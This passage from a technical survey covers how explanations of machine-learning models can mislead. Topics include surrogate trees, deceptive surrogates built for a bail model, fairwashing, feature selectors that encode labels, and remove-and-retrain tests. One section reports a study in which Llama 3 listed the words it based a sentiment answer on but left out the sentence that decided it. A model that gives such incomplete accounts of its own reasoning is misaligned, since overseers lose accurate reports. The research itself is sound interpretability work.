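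They also want the step from explanation to prediction to be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a reader has to do. Chen and colleagues' explainer meets this requirement in a narrow sense, since a reader only has to add up the contributions. But the reader cannot see why a concept received its weight on a particular image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the network computing the weights is a black box, but maintain that the additive form keeps the explanation transparent.

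*FaCT* (2025) avoids distillation by building the sum into the classifier. Each class score exactly equals the sum of its concept contributions, with weights that the classifier computes for each image as it makes the prediction. The explanation is therefore intrinsic, like the rules of a short decision tree. However, the method requires a specially designed classifier, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted to explain networks without changing how well they classify.

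## Surrogate models that match the decisions and misstate the reasons

A surrogate made of a few rules can be read in full, unlike Chen and colleagues' explainer, whose weights are a black box. But this doesn't show that the model being explained reaches its predictions in the same way.

### Extracting trees from neural networks

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. They judged how well the tree described the network only by top-1 agreement, which they called fidelity.

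Ordinary tree-learning algorithms have few examples left near the bottom of a tree because every split divides the data. TREPAN addresses this by generating new examples and labelling them with the network. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the current node. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, before choosing each split.

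The algorithm always expands the node where the tree has most fidelity to gain, which it scores as

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the fraction of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes to keep them readable.

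The table gives their results on four tasks. The last column is calculated from the other three. The calculation assumes that every task has two classes, so two models that are both wrong on the same input must agree.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
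| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Party from votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The trees were more accurate than those that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the true labels. On the protein task they were also smaller, with 10 internal nodes on average against 155. Much of their high fidelity comes from cases that both the tree and the network get right. The promoter tree repeats only 40% of its network's errors, so it is a poor guide to those errors.

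TREPAN partly avoids the problem of the lender's two matching columns. It draws each feature separately, so it would generate applicants who own a home but pay no property tax, and the original model's decisions on them could reveal which column matters. Craven and Shavlik calculated fidelity on ordinary test examples, so the score doesn't reflect this advantage.

### Interpretability without ground truth

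Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, go further and make imitation the definition of interpretability. They deliberately leave out human judgements, which they regard as biased, and true labels, because a model's interpretability should not depend on whether it is right. What counts is how much of the performer's decision boundary (the border between regions of inputs that it classifies differently) another model can learn:

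$$I = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}}$$

$H_{\text{before}}$ is the uncertainty about the boundary before the second model learns from the performer, and $H_{\text{after}}$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues write that a value of 0.9 means the second model can match 90% of the boundary on a given dataset.

Their definition of uncertainty does not support that reading. A model divides the space of inputs into cells, each with one output class, and they define its entropy as the number of ways to assign classes to its cells. With $c$ classes and $C$ cells, this is roughly $c^C$. For unlimited queries, they set $H_{\text{before}}$ to the performer's entropy, $H_B$, and $H_{\text{after}}$ to $H_B - H_A$, or zero if that is negative, where $H_A$ is the second model's entropy. The formula then reduces to

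$$I = \min\left(1, \frac{H_A}{H_B}\right)$$

Suppose the performer has ten cells and two classes, so its entropy is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A surrogate with nine cells has an entropy of 512 and scores 0.5, even if it gets all but one of the performer's cells exactly right. A surrogate with ten cells, all in the wrong places, gets a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy ignores the shape of the cells and plan to include shape in later work. The formula currently compares only the complexity of the two models. The lender's surrogate would score 1 because it and the performer each divide applicants into two groups.

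The experiments use a different calculation. The second model is trained on the performer's predictions, and the calculation uses two of its probabilities for each test image: the one for the performer's class and the highest one for any class. The entropy is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the differences between them. When the models agree on an image, the two probabilities are equal, so the printed formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Smaller differences also give a larger entropy, when they should give a smaller one.

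The experiments do show that the score can change while accuracy stays about the same. In one, the performer received whole photographs of human actions and the second model received cropped versions. Crops that contained the relevant objects, such as a person and an umbrella, gave a higher score than crops from the corners, though accuracy was around 70% for all of them. But the definition of the score does not require the two models to use the same features.

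### Misleading rules for a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built high-fidelity surrogates designed to deceive. They started with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features a model of bail risk should and should not use. The students unanimously rejected race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

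Lakkaraju and Bastani then trained a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the wanted features. One of its rules classified African American men who paid no rent as risky. The classifier was 83.3% accurate on held-out defendants. They built it as a readable set of rules so that they could show it to some participants and test whether people trusted it once they knew how it worked.

They made the surrogates by adapting MUSE, an earlier method that searches a pool of candidate conditions for a set of if-then rules that is easy to read and has high fidelity. They removed from the pool every condition that mentioned a prohibited feature, and added a reward for each wanted feature that appeared in the rules. The search used only the performer's predictions. They produced three surrogates by varying the lists of wanted and prohibited features.

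Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the underlying model's own rules or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all of them that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Participants who trusted the model |
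|---|---|---|---|---|
| The performer's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten people per version, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is large. Participants' written reasons also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared. Participants could not have spotted the problem from fidelity, because the most misleading surrogate scored less than one percentage point below the one that disclosed race and gender. Even the surrogate that disclosed them misdescribed the model it was explaining, because it included the jail and court record.

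Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading surrogate can have perfect fidelity, as in the case of the lender's two columns. They also give a condition for less extreme cases. Let $L$ be the best unrestricted surrogate's rate of disagreement with the performer, $\epsilon_R$ the disagreement between the performer and the best model that avoids the prohibited features, and $\epsilon_A$ the fidelity lost when a surrogate of that second model must also look acceptable. A misleading surrogate exists if

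$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

where $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement that users will tolerate. If the first two quantities are 1% and the third is 0.5%, the sum is 3.5%, so anyone who accepts a fidelity of 96.5% can end up trusting the wrong model.

They explain the bail result by correlation, since the surrogate can reconstruct race from other features, such as zip code. High fidelity is also compatible with another explanation, that race and gender changed few of the original model's decisions in the first place.

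A follow-up with six other students suggests a partial remedy. These students could question MUSE about the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them went on to trust the model. The sample is very small. These students also saw only surrogates, but unlike the earlier participants, they could choose which features the rules had to cover.

### Fairwashing

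A company accused of discrimination would have a motive to misstate its model's reasons deliberately. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that answers a complaint with a surrogate that is fairer than its real model. Their algorithm, LaundryML, lists many possible sets of rules and scores them on errors in copying the real model, unfairness and length. Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction.

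In one experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues, the original model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with an unfairness between men and women of 0.13. The researchers chose the surrogate with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair. It matched 90.8% of the original model's predictions and had an unfairness of 0.058. An auditing tool that orders features by influence ranked gender second for the original model and last for the surrogate.

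A surrogate can narrow the gap by 0.072 by disagreeing with the original model on only 7.2% of one group, an even smaller share of everyone. Average fidelity doesn't show that these disagreements are concentrated where they make the company look better. An auditor who can run the original model can calculate its gap of 0.13 directly from its predictions, so the deception works only on people who see just the surrogate.

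The 2019 surrogates had slightly lower fidelity for people outside the group that had demanded the explanation, so it might have been possible to detect them that way. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such surrogates can also rationalize later decisions about other people and can transfer to other black-box models. The researchers expect such surrogates to be difficult to detect in practice.

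### Explanation or summary

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that separate explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a surrogate reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and people who don't know which ones are wrong cannot rely on any of them.

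Rudin's more important point is that a surrogate can match a model's predictions but reach them in a different way. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race contributed even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond what age and criminal history reveal about it. ProPublica's surrogate may therefore have shown a use of race that doesn't exist in COMPAS, which is the opposite error from the bail model's surrogate, which hid one that did exist.

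Rudin's 90% argument is weaker than the COMPAS example, because anyone who can run both the surrogate and the original model can check whether they agree on a given case and discard the explanation if they don't. A bank can do this for each applicant, though an applicant usually can't. This check doesn't detect a surrogate that agrees for the wrong reasons. Rudin prefers using an interpretable model from the start, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

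People who use surrogates can accept most of this criticism and still defend them as summaries. "Applicants like these are usually declined" may be true and useful even if the original model doesn't use the features that identify those applicants. Rudin herself proposes names such as "summaries of predictions" for this kind of output. Fidelity is a suitable test for such a summary, because the summary is only meant to predict what the original model will do.

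Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) quantify such a claim in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They measure consistency as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. If the performer declines 90% of the applicants in one leaf of a tree, two random applicants from that leaf get the same decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For a tree, consistency equals their second measure, sufficiency, which measures whether every input that fits an explanation gets the same prediction. They call the combination faithfulness, but for a surrogate tree it measures only how well the leaves predict the performer's output.

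Such a summary holds for a particular population. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose explanation omits marsupials, which is reasonable in North America but not in Australia. There may also be more than one good summary. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used LIME to fit local surrogates around each of 250 people in the same census data. Changing how the random variations were sampled altered the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well they predicted the outputs of the model being explained. A reader who took the coefficients as reasons would therefore have got different reasons from summaries that were similarly accurate.

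A close match to a model's predictions also doesn't make a surrogate a good summary of the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate that captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, but the surrogate explained only 67%. An ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs explained 78%, so it gave a better simple account of them than the surrogate did.

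### Agreement on familiar inputs and on new ones

A surrogate can match a model well on average across a neighbourhood but poorly near the point being explained. Burger tested this on a small network that classified points on a plane. He chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, fitted a surrogate to random variations around each, and measured the squared difference between the two models' probabilities on fresh variations. The average was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained.

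Errors within that distance barely affect the average because, with the spread that Burger used, only about 4% of the variations fall there. The surrogates reduced error relative to a constant prediction by an average of 74% over the neighbourhood, but only 26% near the point. Burger deliberately chose hard cases on the decision boundary, but applicants who narrowly miss a loan are also the ones likely to ask for an explanation.

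Truly new inputs are a greater risk. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They simplified one part of the original model rather than training a separate surrogate. Leaving the rest of the model alone should favour a close match.

Friedman and colleagues first studied transformers that had learned to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They simplified attention, the operation by which a transformer selects earlier symbols to use in a prediction, by compressing the vectors that control it from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On unseen patterns,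 the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Another simplification, which forced attention to select a single earlier symbol, erred in the other direction. The simplified model matched the original on unseen patterns too, and diverged only on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Matching the original on one kind of new input therefore did not guarantee a match on another.

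Friedman and colleagues suggest that compression keeps the features that vary most in the data used to fit it. The compressed vectors still distinguished odd from even nesting depths, which may be enough for familiar strings, but they lost finer differences that the original model needed for new strings. Fitting the compression to more varied data might help in some cases, but it would not help much with a feature that matters but is only weakly represented.

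Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. The simplified and original models agreed less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the code. More deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. The models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

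In a more recent example, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate captured about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions both for those incomes and for the top tenth, but only 29% for the bottom tenth. Part of that drop could come from the measure, which divides the error by the variation in the network's predictions, so the same error lowers the score more where the predictions vary little. For the top tenth, the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did, so the unchanged fidelity did not show that the network was still working well.

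### How close a copy can get

Testing on a wider range of inputs reveals mismatches but does not remove them. Stanton and colleagues found a close match hard to achieve even when the student was a neural network, which does not have to be readable. In an easy case, with a small network that recognized handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. For photographs in 100 categories, the best of many training recipes reached only 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks. Students trained to copy an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

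Adding synthetic or altered images to the training data could raise the student's agreement with the teacher on the test set, but it made the teacher harder to match on the training images. With the heaviest alterations, agreement on the training images fell to 60%, even though the student and teacher had the same architecture. A surrogate can be capable of matching the model it imitates and still fail because training does not find the right parameters.

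In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) later also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%. With small training sets, though, closer agreement went along with larger gains from distillation. On the same 100 categories, a student with a tenth of the teacher's data was 25 percentage points more accurate when it learned from the teacher instead of the true labels. In language models, Ramesh and colleagues found that strong students often departed from the teacher on complex reasoning.

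Stanton and colleagues found one way to get almost complete agreement, which was to start the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, the trained student was a poor copy, as usual, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when the share was 37.5%. This method is not available for the surrogates that people can read, because a decision tree cannot start from a neural network's weights.

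## Feature selectors that smuggle the answer into the selection

A rationale is a small set of input features chosen to explain a prediction. When researchers train the network that chooses the features together with a second network that predicts from those features alone, the choice itself can encode the answer. The second network can then reproduce the prediction even if the chosen features don't contain what the prediction depends on.

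### Training a selector and a predictor together

Chen, Song and colleagues introduced L2X, a method of this kind, in *Learning to Explain* (2018). (They are a different group from the one that built the additive explainer for image classifiers.) A selector network reads the whole input and picks $k$ features. A predictor network then receives the input with all but those features set to zero and predicts the performer's output. Because the predictor learns from the performer's outputs rather than true labels, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes L2X as implicitly training a surrogate.

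The goal is to maximize the mutual information between the selected features $X_S$ and the performer's output $Y$:

$$I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)$$

The performer does not change, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the only way to raise the mutual information is to lower the conditional entropy. Computing that entropy directly is impractical. L2X instead minimizes the predictor's average log loss, $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the performer's output. With $M$ for the masked input and $q$ for the predictor's probabilities, this loss has two parts:

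$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid M)\big] = H(Y \mid M) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid M)\,\|\,q(Y \mid M)\big)\big]$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero when the predictor's probabilities equal the true ones, $p$. Then the only way to improve further is to change the selection so that it lowers $H(Y \mid M)$.

INVASE, a method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, lets the number of selected features vary from input to input. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of inclusion, and the loss penalizes each selected feature. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) treats INVASE and L2X as versions of one problem, with L2X fixing the number of features instead of penalizing each one.

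The problem is the step from $X_S$ to $M$. The values of the selected features are supposed to account for the prediction, but the masked input also shows which positions those values came from. *Explaining by Removing* notes that the information-theoretic interpretation of L2X holds only if the predictor gives the correct probabilities for the selected values. Joint training does not ensure this.

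Chen, Song and colleagues tested the selected features on the model being explained, not on the trained predictor. They blanked out everything else and checked whether the model's label stayed the same. Ten words from a film review were enough to preserve the label in 90.8% of cases. People who saw only the ten words matched the model's label for 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the full text. Chen, Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the words help people understand the model. But the selector had read the whole review and learned from the model's outputs, so it may also have picked words that suggest the right answer whether or not the model relied on them.

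### One pixel, 96% accuracy

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify handwritten digits with $k$ set to 1, so the predictor saw only one pixel of each image. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier that saw all 784 pixels.

A toy code shows how this is possible. Suppose that the pixels along the top edge are black in every picture, and that hidden pixels get a marker that no real pixel has. When the selector recognizes a three, it reveals only pixel 3. For a seven it reveals only pixel 7, and so on for all ten digits. The predictor receives one black pixel and 783 markers, and only has to learn which digit goes with which position. Training leads the two networks to this code without anyone programming it, because it lowers their shared loss.

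Ten equally common digits have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. The masked input removes all of that uncertainty, but knowing only that pixel 3 is black removes none of it, because pixel 3 is black in every picture. Jethani and colleagues use the term "encoding" for cases like this, where the choice of features, rather than their values, reveals the answer.

Their first lemma applies when the input fully determines which of $K$ classes is correct. If the classes do not outnumber the features, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected, the best solution to the joint training problem selects at most one feature per input. The proof counts the available messages. With at most $n$ of $D$ features selected, the number of different selections is

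$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}$$

A selector that picks at most one of 784 pixels has 785 possible selections, more than enough to give each of the ten digits its own. Allowing a second pixel raises the number to 307,721. When the input leaves the class uncertain, each selection can stand for a list of class probabilities instead of a single class.

The second lemma covers control flow features, which only steer the computation. For example, suppose the outcome depends on $x_1$ to $x_8$ if $x_{11}$ is at least zero, and on $x_4$ to $x_{10}$ otherwise. Then $x_{11}$ matters in every case. But the selector can use $x_{11}$ to choose which set of features to reveal, and the predictor can use that set to identify the rule to apply. Revealing $x_{11}$ too would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution leaves it out. The lemma requires each branch to end in a different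 set of features.

Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan helps with the prediction, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that names only the scan leaves out the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that a selector can also convey information by blanking out a feature. Suppose that temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. The selector can reveal the temperature on cold days and blank it out on warm ones, so that a blank means "warm". The explanation then omits temperature on every warm day, without any loss of accuracy. When a feature like this has two equally likely cases, the selector can omit it half the time. In the paper's experiments, INVASE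 identified the feature that determined which others mattered in about 51% of cases, and L2X did so in about 58%. INVASE's selections had almost no other errors. It found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features, and at least 99.8% after Ellinson and colleagues corrected this error by hand.

### Keeping the predictor away from the selector

Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to score selections without rewarding those that encode the label. For each training example, a coin toss for each feature determines whether the evaluator receives it. The tosses are independent of the input, so the pattern of visible features carries no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from the features' values. At its optimum, it gives the correct label probabilities for any subset of features. Given only a black pixel 3, it would assign each digit a probability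 of 10%.

EVAL-X was checked on synthetic data with eleven features against separate models trained for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's scores were lower by at most 0.03 on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both approaches ranked the same explanation method first on all three datasets.

Small selections are harder to evaluate in images. When a coin toss decides whether to keep each of 784 pixels, the evaluator is trained on about 392 pixels at a time and practically never on just one, so its score for a one-pixel selection is an extrapolation. A score near chance is still believable, because one pixel cannot identify a digit, but middling scores for small selections are less certain.

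REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. Its predictor trains only on random subsets of the features, while its selector learns to pick a few features from which the predictor can predict well. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so it cannot learn that pixel 3 means "three". As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

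On three synthetic datasets in which $x_{11}$ determines which of two formulas applies, REAL-X selected $x_{11}$ every time, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. On the first dataset, INVASE had a higher AUROC than REAL-X when each method's own predictor was used (0.803 against 0.782), but a lower one under EVAL-X (0.740 against 0.774). However, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections on that dataset, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

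For each method on the image tasks, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that used the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model given the whole image. That rule is reasonable for explanations that don't encode the answer in the selection, but for L2X it picked the one-pixel version.

| Method | Digits: accuracy of the method's own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | Chest X-rays: average rank from radiologists (1 is best) |
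|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

On the digits, the method with the worst selections had the most accurate predictor. BASE-X sometimes revealed no pixels for certain digits, so even an empty selection could serve as a code.

The X-ray task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones in 5,600 images. Every method's own predictor was at least 73% accurate, compared with 78% for a model given the full image. When evaluated with EVAL-X, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X scored between 51.7% and 54.0%, little better than guessing, and REAL-X scored higher. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. They ranked REAL-X first almost every time. Its selections were around the margins of the heart. The rankings are evidence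 of plausibility, because the radiologists judged what would be enough for a diagnosis, not what any network had used.

### Why retraining does not help

The widely used remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) can have the same problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it as an improvement on simple perturbation tests. Researchers remove the features an explanation ranks highest throughout the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the altered inputs look unlike the data the model was trained on.

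A model retrained on masked inputs can learn what the masks mean, because it is tested on the same kind of masks. If researchers keep only the selected pixel in each digit image and blank out the rest, the retrained model can learn that pixel 3 means "three", and its correct predictions will seem to confirm the explanation.

The leak can also count against a good explanation. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A sensible attribution marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The retrained model then reads the side from the position of the blank, its accuracy stays high, and the attribution gets a bad score. For an altered picture $x'$, a class $C$ and the pattern of blanks $B$, Rong and colleagues write

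$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid B) + I(B;C) - I(B;C \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the blanks. The third is the information the blanks would add for someone who already has the altered picture. If the blanks are easy to recognize, the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. With the two sides equally common, the terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the retrained model gets all its information from the blank.

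Rong and colleagues introduce ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels with noisy estimates so that they are hard to recognize, and find that they can then skip the retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are still biased towards blurry attributions.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem through conditional dependence. Let $v$ be a set of features, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 when the explanation method selects exactly that set. An explanation does not encode if

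$$p(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) = p(y \mid x_v = a)$$

for practically every explanation the method gives. It encodes if the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known. In the toy code, the probability of a three given a black pixel 3 is 0.1, but it becomes 1 once we also know that the selector chose pixel 3.

One worked example uses three fair coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each recorded as 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 and is otherwise the opposite. If $c$ is 0, the label follows $b$ in the same way. An explanation that reveals only the coin the label follows hides $c$, which determines which coin is revealed. When $a$ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, since half the time it follows $b$ instead. When $a$ is 1 and the method chose to reveal $a$, the probability is 0.9. The explanation therefore encodes, meaning that the choice of which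 coin to reveal gives information about the label beyond the revealed value.

ROAR gives this selector the best possible score, because removing the revealed coin leaves only $c$ and the irrelevant coin, which together carry no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, a related test. EVAL-X does better, which we can show by calculating the remaining uncertainty about the label in bits.

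| Coins revealed | Encodes? | Uncertainty given the values and the choice | Uncertainty as EVAL-X measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin the label follows | No | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Only the coin the label follows | Yes | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Always $a$ | No | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always $c$ | No | 1 | 1 |

Joint training minimizes the third column, where the top two explanations tie, so a penalty on features favours the one that encodes. EVAL-X ranks the full explanation first. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that no explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score encodes, a property they call weak detection. Strong detection requires every non-encoding explanation to score above every encoding one, and EVAL-X fails this test because it ranks the second row ahead of the two below it.

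The failure matters when researchers want very short explanations. If only one coin is allowed, the encoding explanation has the best possible EVAL-X score. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a similar simulation, it produced this kind of encoding on at least 80% of inputs. In an image task where a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label, it did so on every input. Separate training prevents arbitrary codes like the one for digits, but a tight limit on features can still exclude the feature that determines which others matter.

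Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight $\alpha$ times the average mutual information between $y$ and $E_v$ given the revealed values. This information is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. For the second row of the table, it is 0.15 bits. With $\alpha = 20$, the value in all their experiments, the penalty is 2.9 bits and the total loss is 3.6 bits. A non-encoding explanation can never do worse than guessing without any features, which gives a loss of 1 bit here, so a higher total is a sign of encoding.

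The penalty's weight has to be large enough for the explanation being tested, and slighter encoding requires a larger weight. But the penalty is computed from trained models, and a large weight also magnifies their errors, so an explanation that doesn't encode can fail the test if those models are poor.

Puli and colleagues applied STRIPE-X to a language model, Llama 3. They wrote film reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives in place or told the reader to swap them. The model had to give the sentiment and list the words it had based this on. In more than 70% of cases it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Converted to bits, the explanations scored 0.72 under EVAL-X, which is better than guessing, and 4.0 under STRIPE-X. The prompt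 did tell the model to include every word it had looked at, but it also asked for as few words as possible, which may have encouraged the omission. (Free-text explanations can also give the answer away in their wording.)

### Selectors that cannot encode

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, propose preventing such leaks by requiring that the probability of a selection depend only on the values it reveals. They tested earlier methods on a problem with ten binary features, which is small enough to calculate the best accuracy a selector without leaks could reach with any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that limit, which shows that they leak.

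An alternative, SUWR, reveals features step by step. Each choice depends only on the values already revealed, and SUWR never takes a feature back, so its selection cannot encode hidden values. The drawback is that SUWR makes the first choice before any values are revealed, so it must make that choice in the same way for every input.

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but fill hidden features with random draws from their usual range of values, so that the predictor cannot easily detect which features are hidden. Their method typically found the steering feature in every case and took about five seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE. Because the method draws each feature separately, an unusual combination of values could in principle still reveal which ones are fake, but they found no sign of this even with highly correlated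 features.

### Uncertainty given the values alone

The conditional entropy that joint training lowers, $H(Y \mid M)$, is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the selected values and can also interpret the selector's choice. An explanation should be scored on the uncertainty left for someone who has only the values. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(Y \mid x_v = a)\big] = H(Y \mid M) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid M)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_v = a)\big)\big]$$

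EVAL-X estimates the left side, and the last term is how much encoding inflates the explanation's score. This term is 0.17 bits for the explanation that hides $c$ and 3.32 bits for the toy code for digits. Without encoding, it is zero and the two measures agree.

To explain an existing model, $Y$ also has to be that model's output. Jethani and colleagues' experiments used true labels, so the 86.7% for REAL-X shows that the selected pixels contain information about the digit, not that an existing classifier relies on them. Puli and colleagues observe that the literature often mixes the aims of explaining labels and explaining a model. SUWR guarantees that its own predictor used only the revealed features, but this guarantee doesn't cover a model trained earlier.

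Even with the right $Y$, an explanation can get a perfect score while giving the wrong reason. With the lender's two matching columns, an explanation that selects property tax for every applicant cannot encode, because its selection never varies. It also leaves no uncertainty about the decisions, so STRIPE-X subtracts nothing and the explanation scores perfectly, even though the performer does not use that column.

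A list of features also does not show how the model combined them. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly names the winner of a ski event held three years after her debut in 2021. An explanation might select the words for the event and the date, which are the informative ones, but a reader still could not tell whether the model had worked out the year and recalled who won or had produced the name in some other way.

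## Scoring explanations by the predictive power of the features they name

Researchers can also score the output of LIME, SHAP or any other explainer by how well it predicts the model's decisions, without training a second network alongside the model. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), for attributions on tabular data such as loan files or medical records. AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for one record, finds the records most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model gave them the same prediction.

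### Earlier metrics without an answer key

Zhang and colleagues had already tried to evaluate pixel attributions for images without a ground truth in 2019, partly because ground truths often depend on assumptions about the network. A researcher who adds an irrelevant object to a picture and expects its pixels to get zero attribution assumes that the network has learned to ignore the object. If it hasn't, an accurate explainer scores badly because of the network's mistake. Such tests also need specially built datasets. And existing tests did not check the sizes of the attributions, although a pixel with twice the attribution of another should contribute twice as much to the output.

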